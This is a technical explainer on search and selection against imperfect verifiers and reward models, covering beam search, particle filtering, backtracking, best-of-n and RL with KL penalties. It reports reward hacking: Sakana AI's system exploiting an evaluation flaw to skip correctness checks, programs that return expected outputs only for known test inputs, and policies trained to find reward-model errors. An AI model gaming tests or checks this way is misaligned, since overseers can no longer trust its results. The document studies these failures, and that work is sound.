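1. Draw K candidates for the first step of the solution from the base policy.
2. Score every candidate with the verifier and keep the b best.
3. Continue each of these b partial solutions with K/b different next steps, which gives K candidates again.
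4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all b solutions are complete.

In mathematics, a step is usually a line or sentence of working. The search ends with b finished solutions, and a separate rule picks one if the user needs a single answer.

The verifier can be a process reward model, which predicts whether the latest step is correct, or a *value model*, which predicts how likely the base policy is to reach a correct final answer from the partial solution. A value model is easier to train because it needs only complete solutions and a check of their final answers, while a process reward model needs a label for every step. People can write these labels, but in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) produced them more cheaply by having the base policy finish the solution several times from each step and measuring how often the final answer was right. A process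 reward model trained on such labels is in effect a value model.

### How errors compound

Suppose the candidates at every step include a correct partial solution, and each pruning keeps a correct one with probability 0.95. The chance that a correct solution survives ten prunings is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

| Chance of surviving one pruning | After 10 prunings | After 30 prunings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
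| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

These lengths are realistic, since Yu and colleagues allowed up to 10 steps on GSM8K and up to 30 on MATH. The calculation assumes that prunings at different steps are independent. In practice, a verifier that judges one step of a problem well probably judges the next one well too, so the losses will be concentrated on some problems.

Optimization also accumulates across steps. The simplest search keeps only the best candidate at each step. With eight candidates, each step is a best-of-8 selection with a KL divergence of up to 1.2 nats. These divergences add, so a ten-step solution can end up 12 nats from the base policy. Best-of-8 on finished answers generates the same amount of text but moves only 1.2 nats from the base policy. Best-of-n would need about 460,000 samples to reach 12 nats.

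The limit on rare answers weakens in the same way. Best-of-8 can make an answer at most eight times as likely as it is under the base policy. The ten-step search can multiply an answer's probability by up to eight at each step, or up to about a billion over all ten.

Step-by-step search can quickly find answers that the model rarely produces on its own, which is useful when the verifier is accurate. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that guidance which at most doubles the probability of each step can still make a whole answer 2^H times as likely, where H is the number of steps. Finding that answer among finished samples takes time proportional to 2^H, while guided sampling with a perfect value model takes time roughly proportional to H. With an inaccurate verifier, the search can be just as quick to reach rare answers that the verifier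 badly overrates.

### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws independent solutions. They fine-tuned two base policies, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and trained a value model and a process reward model from each. They ran the search on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH. At each step, they generated eight candidates for every solution they kept, and they raised the number of finished solutions from 1 to 32.

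Their metric was coverage, not the accuracy of a single selected answer. With one finished solution, search was clearly better, leading by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the process reward model. In the same setup, repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH with the value model, repeated sampling overtook search at only 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

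The deficit was larger on harder problems. The table shows the difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For the last row, the training data contained no problems of the hardest level.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
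| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The process reward models did worse here, perhaps because they were trained on a public dataset that Yu and colleagues found noisy and in which some steps had no labels.

In this comparison, search still gained coverage from a larger budget, but more slowly than repeated sampling did. In another test, Yu and colleagues kept eight solutions at every step and used a larger budget to generate more candidates for the verifier to choose from. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

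Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions favors the search, because it generates about eight times as much text for each one. If both methods generated the same amount of text, the crossover would come even earlier. But measuring coverage favors repeated sampling, because a selector still has to find the correct answer among the 32. The selectors that Brown and colleagues tested rarely picked answers that the base policy seldom writes. The results therefore apply most directly to tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs, and less to tasks where the user will see only one answer.

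### Why the searches failed

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches step by step. They counted a partial solution as valid if the base policy could still reach the right answer from it, which they tested with 4 completions on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. They attributed 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model to pruning, in which the verifier discarded every valid partial solution available. In the rest, the base policy had produced no valid partial solution at some step.

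They also looked at the first pruning alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the rate at which the verifier kept one barely rose, leveled off or even fell. Pruning failed most often when valid candidates were rare, which is also when search would be most useful.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to rely less on the verifier's ranking. The first picks candidates at random but favors those with higher scores. A temperature sets how strongly the scores count, and a high temperature makes the choice almost uniform. The second completes each partial solution once and uses the verifier's score for the completed solution. The table shows the change in the share of prunings that keep a valid candidate, in percentage points.

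| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Score of one completion | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At temperature 10, if the scores lie between 0 and 1, the top candidate is at most about 1.1 times as likely to survive as the bottom one. Choosing eight of 64 candidates in this nearly random way was better than keeping the eight with the highest scores, probably because the top eight often continue the same partial solution and share its mistakes, while a random eight are more varied. Yu and colleagues reported these gains for single prunings, but not how much the sampling improves a complete search.

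### Beam search against best-of-n

Snell and colleagues saw a related pattern in final accuracy a year earlier. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. For both methods, they chose the final answer with a vote weighted by the verifier's scores.

Beam search was much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. A stronger variant, *lookahead search*, generated up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but lookahead search generally did worst at the same total budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra steps using up the budget and partly to the search exploiting the verifier more.

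They then sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base policy solved them. In the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. In the next two, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group. They argue that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so a stronger search mainly amplifies any misleading cues the verifier has learned. On harder problems, the base policy rarely finds the whole solution by itself and needs the verifier's guidance.

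This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that search falls furthest behind on hard problems, but the difference in metric probably explains much of the conflict. On a hard problem, a rare correct solution counts fully towards coverage but is seldom selected as the final answer. On an easy problem, both methods usually have a correct solution in the pool, so coverage stays high even when search adds high-scoring wrong solutions that make the final selection worse.

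*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested beam search on several newer models. Accuracy fell steadily as beam size grew for non-reasoning models and for reasoning models that do best with short chains of thought. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, which handle long chains better, accuracy flattened or declined. This result concerns beam search as a method and doesn't by itself show that a verifier's errors were the cause.

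### What an exploited evaluator looks like

Some of Snell and colleagues' searches produced overly short solutions of one or two steps, and others padded the end with filler. On a problem that required converting 42 "baps" into "daps", the search reached the right answer, 40, and the process reward model scored that step 0.92. The search then added lines saying that the solution was finished, repeated them, and added blank steps. Most of this filler scored between 0.90 and 0.91. Filler contains nothing that could be wrong, so selecting by the latest score alone does little to favor useful steps over it.

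In another example, about the sum of a geometric sequence, the search kept a step claiming that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The claim is irrelevant, and it is false because 255/512 is 0.498046875. The process reward model scored the step 0.10, about the same as the steps before it.

Snell and colleagues first trained a process reward model on public human labels, but even best-of-n could easily exploit it. They suspect this was because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which differ from PaLM 2's.

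Search can also exploit a verifier that is an ordinary program. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, from early 2025, used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. Each round of an evolutionary search starts from the best programs of the previous round. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts couldn't confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let programs skip the correctness check. The system could also find other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks.

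Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces more of the statement. In it, Sakana AI credits an outside reader with finding the flaw, apologizes, and promises to revise its paper. The company also made the evaluation code more robust. Such a flaw is particularly dangerous in evolutionary search because later programs can inherit the exploit from a high-scoring program.

### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

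Guided search can still win if the verifier is good enough. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) estimate how good it has to be in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They consider a single pruning step with n candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The verifier's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the correct candidate scores Δ higher than the others on average.

The correct candidate gets only one draw from the noise, while the search picks out the luckiest of the n − 1 wrong ones. For large n, the highest wrong score is about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) above the wrong candidates' average. It catches up with the correct candidate's expected score at

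n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The ratio Δ/σ also determines how often the correct candidate outscores a single wrong one, which is easier to measure.

| Δ/σ | Correct candidate outscores a wrong one | n̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 8 |
| 2.33 | 95% | 16 |
| 3 | 98% | 91 |

Small improvements in the verifier therefore allow much larger searches. Dalal and colleagues treat n̂ as the largest useful number of candidates and expect search beyond it to do harm, though they call the estimate conservative. It is very conservative, since with 16 candidates and Δ/σ = 2.33, the correct one still scores highest about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. As the theory of calibration curves showed, independent normal errors of equal size can't make selection worse than random at any n. The formula is more useful for ranking verifiers than for predicting when accuracy falls.

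Their experiment shows how much the scorer matters. They ran the same beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, once with a process reward model and once with perplexity, a measure of how confident the base policy is in its own text. The search kept up to four partial solutions, chosen from up to 16 candidates.

| Base policy | Accuracy without search | Change with process reward model | Change with perplexity |
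|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | +3.4 points | about 0 |

Since independent noise can't explain a loss, perplexity probably favors some kinds of wrong step, such as fluent ones. All three models did best with the process reward model at the largest size tested, so the experiment doesn't show where its benefit ends. Testing more would have been slow, because one run on one subject at this size took about a week on one graphics processor.

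The evidence for guided search is therefore strongest at small budgets, on problems of medium difficulty, and with a verifier that suits the base policy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) recommends choosing the method for each combination of base policy, reward model and problem, because the reward model affects both the search and the choice of final answer. Snell and colleagues found that picking the best method for each level of difficulty nearly outperformed best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation (for example, 16 solutions instead of 64). But they didn't count the computation they used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

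### Sampling in place of pruning

Beam search treats a score of 0.81 as better than 0.80, even if the verifier can't tell the two apart. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, replace this strict cutoff with *particle filtering*, a standard statistical method for tracking something through noisy observations. Their algorithm carries N partial solutions and repeats three operations:

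1. Add one step to each partial solution.
2. Score all N with the process reward model.
3. Draw N new partial solutions from the current ones, with replacement, where a partial solution with score r has a probability proportional to e^r.

Good partial solutions tend to appear several times in the new set and weak ones tend to disappear, but a weak one can still survive. If four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their probabilities in each draw are 34%, 31%, 19% and 17%, whereas a beam search that keeps two would always drop the last two. Drawing at random this way applies to the whole search the same kind of random choice that Yu and colleagues tried on single prunings.

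Puri and colleagues tested their method on the same 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64 solutions. The main competing method was DVTS, which runs several independent beam searches in parallel.

| Base policy | One answer | Best-of-n | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
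| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

With the 8B Llama model, DVTS needed 128 solutions to match particle filtering with 8. Every method used the same reward model, so the gains come from how the algorithms used its scores. Puri and colleagues didn't run plain beam search because earlier tests had found it weaker than DVTS at budgets above 16. DVTS and particle filtering also beat best-of-n for all four base policies, which is further evidence that guided search can outperform best-of-n at moderate budgets.

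### Backtracking

Particle filtering can't repair an early mistake once every surviving solution contains it. Random sampling also lets small, systematic errors build up, as Rohatgi and colleagues show with a toy example. In it, the base policy writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no *c*. The value model is exact, except that it overrates every partial answer ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε.

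With ε = 0.1, sampling each letter in proportion to its probability times its value produces the letter "a" 52.4% of the time instead of the intended 50%. The difference is hard to notice in an answer of 100 letters. In an answer of 10,000 letters, the expected number of a's is 5,238, almost five standard deviations above the intended 5,000. All of these answers are still correct, but they are very different from a typical correct answer from the base policy.

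Their algorithm, VGB, can delete steps as well as add them. It holds one partial solution y, whose value the model estimates as V(y), and gives each possible move a weight:

- deleting the last step: V(y)
- adding step a: π(a | y) · V(y + a)

It then picks a move at random in proportion to these weights. Suppose V(y) is 0.4 and there are three possible next steps.

| Move | Probability under base policy | Value of result | Weight | Chance of this move |
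|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add step A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Add step B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 26% |
| Add step C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Delete the last step | | | 0.40 | 57% |

If the value model were exact, the weights of the three continuations would add up to V(y), because the value of a partial solution is the average value of its continuations. VGB would then go back exactly half the time. Here the weights add up to only 0.30, so the model's score is too high for y or too low for its continuations. This raises the chance of going back above one half, which lets later scores correct earlier ones.

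If the scores of finished solutions are exact, VGB returns those solutions in the right proportions even when its values for unfinished ones are wrong. Those errors only make it slower. If we multiply each weight by π(y), the base policy's probability of writing y, then adding step a has weight π(y + a) · V(y + a), and so does deleting it. In the long run, a random walk with this symmetry visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished solution has only one connection, to the version without its last step, and the weight of that connection depends only on the finished solution's own probability and score.

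Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every intermediate value is right to within a factor of 1 + ε, the number of moves needed grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. Since a walk may end on an unfinished solution, the total time to get a finished one grows as H³, or H² with a small change to the algorithm. If the final scores are inexact, VGB can't remove their errors, but intermediate errors still don't multiply with length. On right-or-wrong tasks, VGB aims to return correct answers in the same relative proportions as the base policy, rather than search for the single highest score as beam search does.

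The experiments are small. In the three-letter task with a trained value model, VGB's answers were closer to the correct distribution than those of step-by-step sampling without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. In another task, where a language model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 without backtracking, while the variety of test cases was about the same. GPT-4o mini also rated VGB's sentences as more coherent when they had to avoid the letter "e". These gains mostly required more computation, and the main experiments didn't include the mathematics benchmarks used to compare beam search and particle filtering.

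## Why does sampling give fluent text where stronger optimizers can give gibberish?

Best-of-n and the step-by-step searches of the previous section choose among text that the base policy wrote, so their bad picks may be padded, irrelevant or wrong, but they are usually fluent. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the text, and direct search over tokens doesn't need a language model. With an imperfect reward model, both can produce gibberish.

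### What the base policy proposes

The *support* of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Best-of-n can return only samples from the base policy, so its output is always within that policy's support.

The base policy could in principle produce any text, including any string of random tokens, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small. In practice, sampling rarely finds very unlikely text. A type of output with probability e^−30 under the base policy takes about 10^13 draws, on average, to appear once. At a thousand answers per second, that would take more than 300 years, and the output would still need the highest score to be selected.

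This calculation applies to types of output rather than single texts. If the tokens of a sensible 200-token answer average one nat of surprisal, that exact answer has a probability of e^−200. The base policy still writes a sensible answer nearly every time because there are so many of them. Best-of-n sampling is very unlikely to draw gibberish because all gibberish texts together have a tiny probability.

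We can estimate how unlikely gibberish is. Suppose that at each position, the tokens that make no sense in context have a combined probability of 1%. One stray token in a 100-token answer is then common, and best-of-n can easily select an answer that contains one. Seven senseless tokens in a row, starting at a given position, have a probability of 10^−14, which is a surprisal of about 32 nats. For a hundred in a row, the surprisal is about 460 nats. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, since a model that has begun to write nonsense tends to assign more probability to further nonsense, but it would have to be hundreds of nats lower for best-of-n to be likely to find such an answer.

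A particular string of random tokens is even less likely. With tokens chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the average negative log-probability under any model is at least 10.8 nats per token, or at least about 1,080 nats for a string of 100 tokens.

But sampled text is only as fluent as the base policy. The muddled sentence about tornadoes in Gao and colleagues' riddle example came from a fairly small model, which presumably produced such sentences often.

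### Truncated sampling

Many developers cut off unlikely tokens during sampling, which turns the practical limit into a strict one. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probabilities of the excluded tokens to zero and scale up those of the tokens they keep.

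Suppose five tokens could come next, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two and raises them to 62.5% and 37.5%. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, since the first two add up to only 80%. Under either method, an answer that needs the fifth token has zero probability, so it can't appear however many samples are drawn.

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens less likely, but they can still be sampled. For example, if a token is a thousandth as likely as the top token at a temperature of 1, it is about a nineteen-thousandth as likely at 0.7.

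Truncation also removes good answers that need an unusual word. It doesn't improve the remaining answers, and because they gain the probability of the excluded ones, common kinds of bad answer can become slightly more common.

### How reinforcement learning leaves the base policy behind

Best-of-n keeps text fluent because its KL divergence grows slowly. In its post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI calls this slow growth the method's main limitation, since it makes best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

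In reinforcement learning, the policy that generates the samples changes after every update. If each update makes a high-scoring phrase 10% more likely, then after 300 updates the phrase is about 2.6 trillion times as likely as it was at the start, provided it was rare enough initially. Best-of-n can multiply a probability by at most n, so it would need at least 2.6 trillion samples to do the same.

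Training can only reward text that the policy samples, but it can reach strange text gradually. An early policy might add one exclamation mark too many, and the reward model might score that answer slightly higher. Training then makes exclamation marks more common, so later policies sample answers with five or ten of them, which training can also reward.

Without a constraint, training keeps pushing the policy toward higher reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the standard objective is flawed because it leads to "distribution collapse", in which the model becomes a degenerate distribution. The average reward is highest when the policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring texts, so any variety beyond those texts lowers it. This would be true even with a perfect reward model. With an imperfect one, the texts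 the policy collapses onto may also be nonsense.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of gibberish. GPT-2 was trained to continue book excerpts with 24 more tokens, and the reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Without a KL penalty, the model gave the same continuation in all six samples shown, for three unrelated excerpts, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

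They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its output. The samples then differed from one another but were still gibberish, made of recurring words such as "instantly", "Liam" and "Love this ride". Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it resembles the base policy's. Both gibberish policies scored about +8.0 on average, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive under the classifier.

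The results were very different with the KL penalty, which the researchers adjusted to keep the policy about 10 nats from the original model. They also replaced the classifier with a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons. The continuations were ordinary prose about smiling policemen and friendly strangers, and people preferred them to the original model's 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce fluent text when something keeps the policy close to the original model.

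The penalty works by charging for improbable text. The policy receives

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

where r is the score from the reward model, π is the policy in training, ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π makes a text e^300 times as likely as ρ does, the charge is 300β. With β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, that is 30 points, on a scale where the original model's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Gibberish would need an extraordinary score to be worth it. With a small β, a moderately inflated score is enough.

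### Summaries at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Summarizing a Reddit post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". Best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to move that far from its starting point.

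Summaries of posts about gymnastics, scars and a secretive girlfriend use much the same phrases. Nearly all of them include a complaint about something "negatively effecting" the writer's life and the invented word "thoghtwise" or a variant. Stiennon and colleagues call the summaries long, low in quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", but note that they still convey the rough gist of each post.

So the text had collapsed less completely than in the experiment with Amazon reviews. The score still depended on the content of the post, and the policy kept enough of that content to score well. The rest of each summary had become formulaic text that the reward model scored too highly.

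### Why a reward model can like gibberish

A reward model trained on human preferences can give a high score to text that any person would reject, because the people who supplied the preferences never saw such text. They compared answers from language models, and nearly all of those answers were fluent. A reward model can predict such comparisons well without learning that missing punctuation or repeated nonsense is bad.

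The KL penalty therefore has a second purpose, which Stiennon and colleagues describe as keeping the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on. Sampling from the base policy has the same benefit, as long as the training comparisons used text from a similar model. In best-of-n, the reward model then scores the kind of text it was trained on, except for the rare answers at the very top of the ranking.

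Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, offer some evidence that reward models behave differently on unfamiliar text. They trained two reward models on the same comparisons in different orders, measured how much the two disagreed about each answer, and used a third, larger reward model to supply the gold reward. Among ordinary answers from the base policy, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with gold reward (−0.05). Among answers from a policy trained to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70. Strong disagreement was therefore a sign of a bad answer mainly among answers that the base policy would hardly ever write.

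### Deliberate searches for overrated text

Bukharin and colleagues, at Nvidia and the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced those unusual answers by using reinforcement learning to find a reward model's mistakes. They rewarded a policy for answers that scored above the average ordinary answer on the target reward model but very low on a second one. The reward they describe has no KL term, so no part of it favors fluent text.

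The experiments covered three reward models that were among the best on a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the policy's answer above an ordinary one but people preferred the ordinary one. The table compares this method with two simpler ones. One continued ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The other, TextFooler, replaced words in an existing answer with synonyms and kept the versions whose scores rose most.

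| Target reward model | Policy trained to find mistakes | Ordinary training continued too long | Synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70B model could reward long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model could reward answers with no punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly at best between reward models, which suggests that the weaknesses come from the particulars of each model's training more than from general properties of reward models.

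Language models were not always good judges of these answers. People counted 83% of the attacks against the 70B reward model as successes, but Llama 3.1 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues think the text that fooled the reward model may also have fooled the judge. An experiment that relies on a language model to detect gibberish could therefore miss some of it.

These results show that recent reward models can overrate text that is plainly bad. They don't show that such text gets the highest scores, because an attack only had to beat an average ordinary answer, not the best of 64. Humans also judged only about 50 pairs for each method.

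The second column of the table is closer to what happens when a developer trains for too long. Bukharin and colleagues found that the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary training against a modern reward model doesn't usually produce gibberish, even when it runs three times too long. Gibberish appeared only when researchers removed the KL penalty, made it very weak, or deliberately searched for errors.

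### Direct search over tokens

A token search starts from some text, tries replacing individual tokens and keeps the changes that raise the score. It does not use the base policy's probabilities, so it will keep a change that ruins the grammar if the score goes up. If a reward model overrates some senseless string, this search could in principle find it in a few thousand evaluations, whereas best-of-n would need more samples than anyone could draw.

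Experiments have found weaker effects than this argument suggests. TextFooler succeeded in at most a fifth of cases. Bukharin and colleagues explain that such methods change an answer's meaning only slightly, so they rarely make the target reward model and the judges disagree. Kwa and colleagues let their search change any token and still found no extreme scores. Searching over text is also difficult because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts the way an image's pixels can.

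The evidence that strong optimization yields gibberish therefore comes mostly from reinforcement learning. Nothing in token search keeps the text fluent, clearly, but it's less clear how much the search can raise the score by giving up fluency.

### Fluent answers that exploit the scorer

One of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs shows that a model can write fluently and still produce what they describe as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the worst possible score while keeping its output close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write explicit text in response to any prompt.

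The restriction on what best-of-n can return has the same weakness. It excludes text that the base policy almost never writes, but it doesn't exclude the many kinds of bad answer that the policy writes often. The table uses made-up but plausible rates for a chatbot.

| Type of answer | Share of base policy's answers | Chance of at least one in 8 samples | In 64 samples | In 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
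| Confident but wrong | 10% | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Much longer than it needs to be | 5% | 34% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Opens by flattering the user | 2% | 15% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| Seven senseless tokens in a row at a given place | 10^−14 | about 10^−13 | under 10^−12 | 10^−11 |

If the reward model overrates any of the first three types, 64 samples are usually enough to exploit the error. The polished but wrong programs that scored highest in Gui and colleagues' tests fit this description.

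The same applies to answers written to pass a test. Suppose the base policy never solves a programming problem, but one in 200 of its programs recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs for those inputs alone. Such a program may be readable. A thousand samples contain at least one 99% of the time, and selection returns it because no other kind passes.

### Copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using up to 60,000 human comparisons. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers found this worrying. The models copied 71% of their sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news, and labelers liked the first three sentences of the source even more than the models' summaries.

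Copied summaries were more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the fine-tuned model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each task for the original model. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying, because that is a quick way to verify a summary. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes this as a case where the labelers' preferences didn't match the company's own.

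A copied sentence is as fluent as its source, so no fluency check would have caught the copying. Best-of-n would probably have led to copying too. The model began 10.4% of its news summaries with the article's first three words before preference training, and 78% afterward. If the 10.4% rate were the same for every article, eight samples from the original model would include at least one such summary 58% of the time.

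### Longer answers as n grows

Length is the best-studied bias that leaves text fluent, because it is easy to measure. Stiennon and colleagues measured it by asking labelers to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The final models wrote summaries that were longer than the human-written ones, and correcting for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points.

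The bias also appears outside summaries. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 outputs from a chat model and their scores from a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

If scores and lengths are roughly normal with a correlation of c, the answer that best-of-n selects is longer than average by c times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, measured in standard deviations of length. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.37, mean length of 250 words and standard deviation of 100 words.

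| n | Expected maximum of n normal draws | Average length of selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 250 words |
| 8 | 1.42 | 303 words |
| 64 | 2.34 | 337 words |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 370 words |

More than half of the extra length at n = 64 is already there at n = 8. After that, length grows slowly.

Measurements on real answers show an effect in the same direction. *RRM* (2024) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on additional pairs designed to remove irrelevant cues. Each model selected the best of 8 and the best of 64 answers to the same prompts, and the ordinary model selected longer answers in both cases. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found less length bias in the answers selected by best-of-n when the reward model was corrected for length, for models from both the Qwen and Gemma families.

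A single pool of answers per prompt is enough to measure how length changes with n. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) draws 50 answers per prompt, ranks them by score and computes the average length at each rank. Putting these averages into Nakano and colleagues' formula in place of the true reward would give the expected length at every n up to 50. The same method would work for flattery, headings or any other feature that a program can detect.

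But longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation between score and length isn't always an error. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between score and length for reward models trained to have no length bias. According to the paper, this training slightly overcorrected, and the paper's own adjustment raised the correlation to 0.44. Telling a bias from a sensible preference requires a comparison like Stiennon and colleagues', in which people judge the same pairs.

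### Repeated selection with retraining

Best-of-n is limited to answers sampled from the original model only while that model remains the base policy. A developer can draw n answers to each of many prompts, train the model on the highest-scoring ones and use the new model as the base policy for another round. Each round is ordinary best-of-n selection, but the later rounds sample from a policy that training has already changed.

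Suppose training copies the winners' distribution exactly and every round uses the same reward model. The chance that a first-round winner falls below quantile u of the original ranking is uⁿ. The second round picks the best of n such winners, so the chance that its winner falls below u is (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). Two rounds of best-of-64 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096, and k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k. Eight rounds of best-of-64 use 512 samples per prompt but are equivalent to about 2.8 × 10^14 samples in a single round, which is enough to reach an output with an original probability of e^−30.

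Real training can't copy this distribution exactly, because an answer with a probability of 10^−14 won't appear among the first round's samples. But the model can learn a tendency from the winners. If they are longer than average, the new model writes longer answers on average, and because their lengths still vary, the longest may be longer than anything the original model would have produced.

In the simplest version of this case, scores are normally distributed in every round and training restores their original spread. Each round of best-of-64 then raises the average score by 2.34 standard deviations. Shifting the average by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2, so the divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds.

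| Rounds of best-of-64 | Equivalent n if training copies the winners exactly | KL from original policy (nats) | KL if training restores the spread (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 11 |
| 4 | 17 million | 15.6 | 44 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32.3 | 176 |

The last column grows like the KL divergence of reinforcement learning without a penalty, because both methods draw each new set of samples from a model that has already changed. A developer who repeats best-of-n this way should expect the risks of reinforcement learning, including the loss of fluency, even though each selection seems modest.

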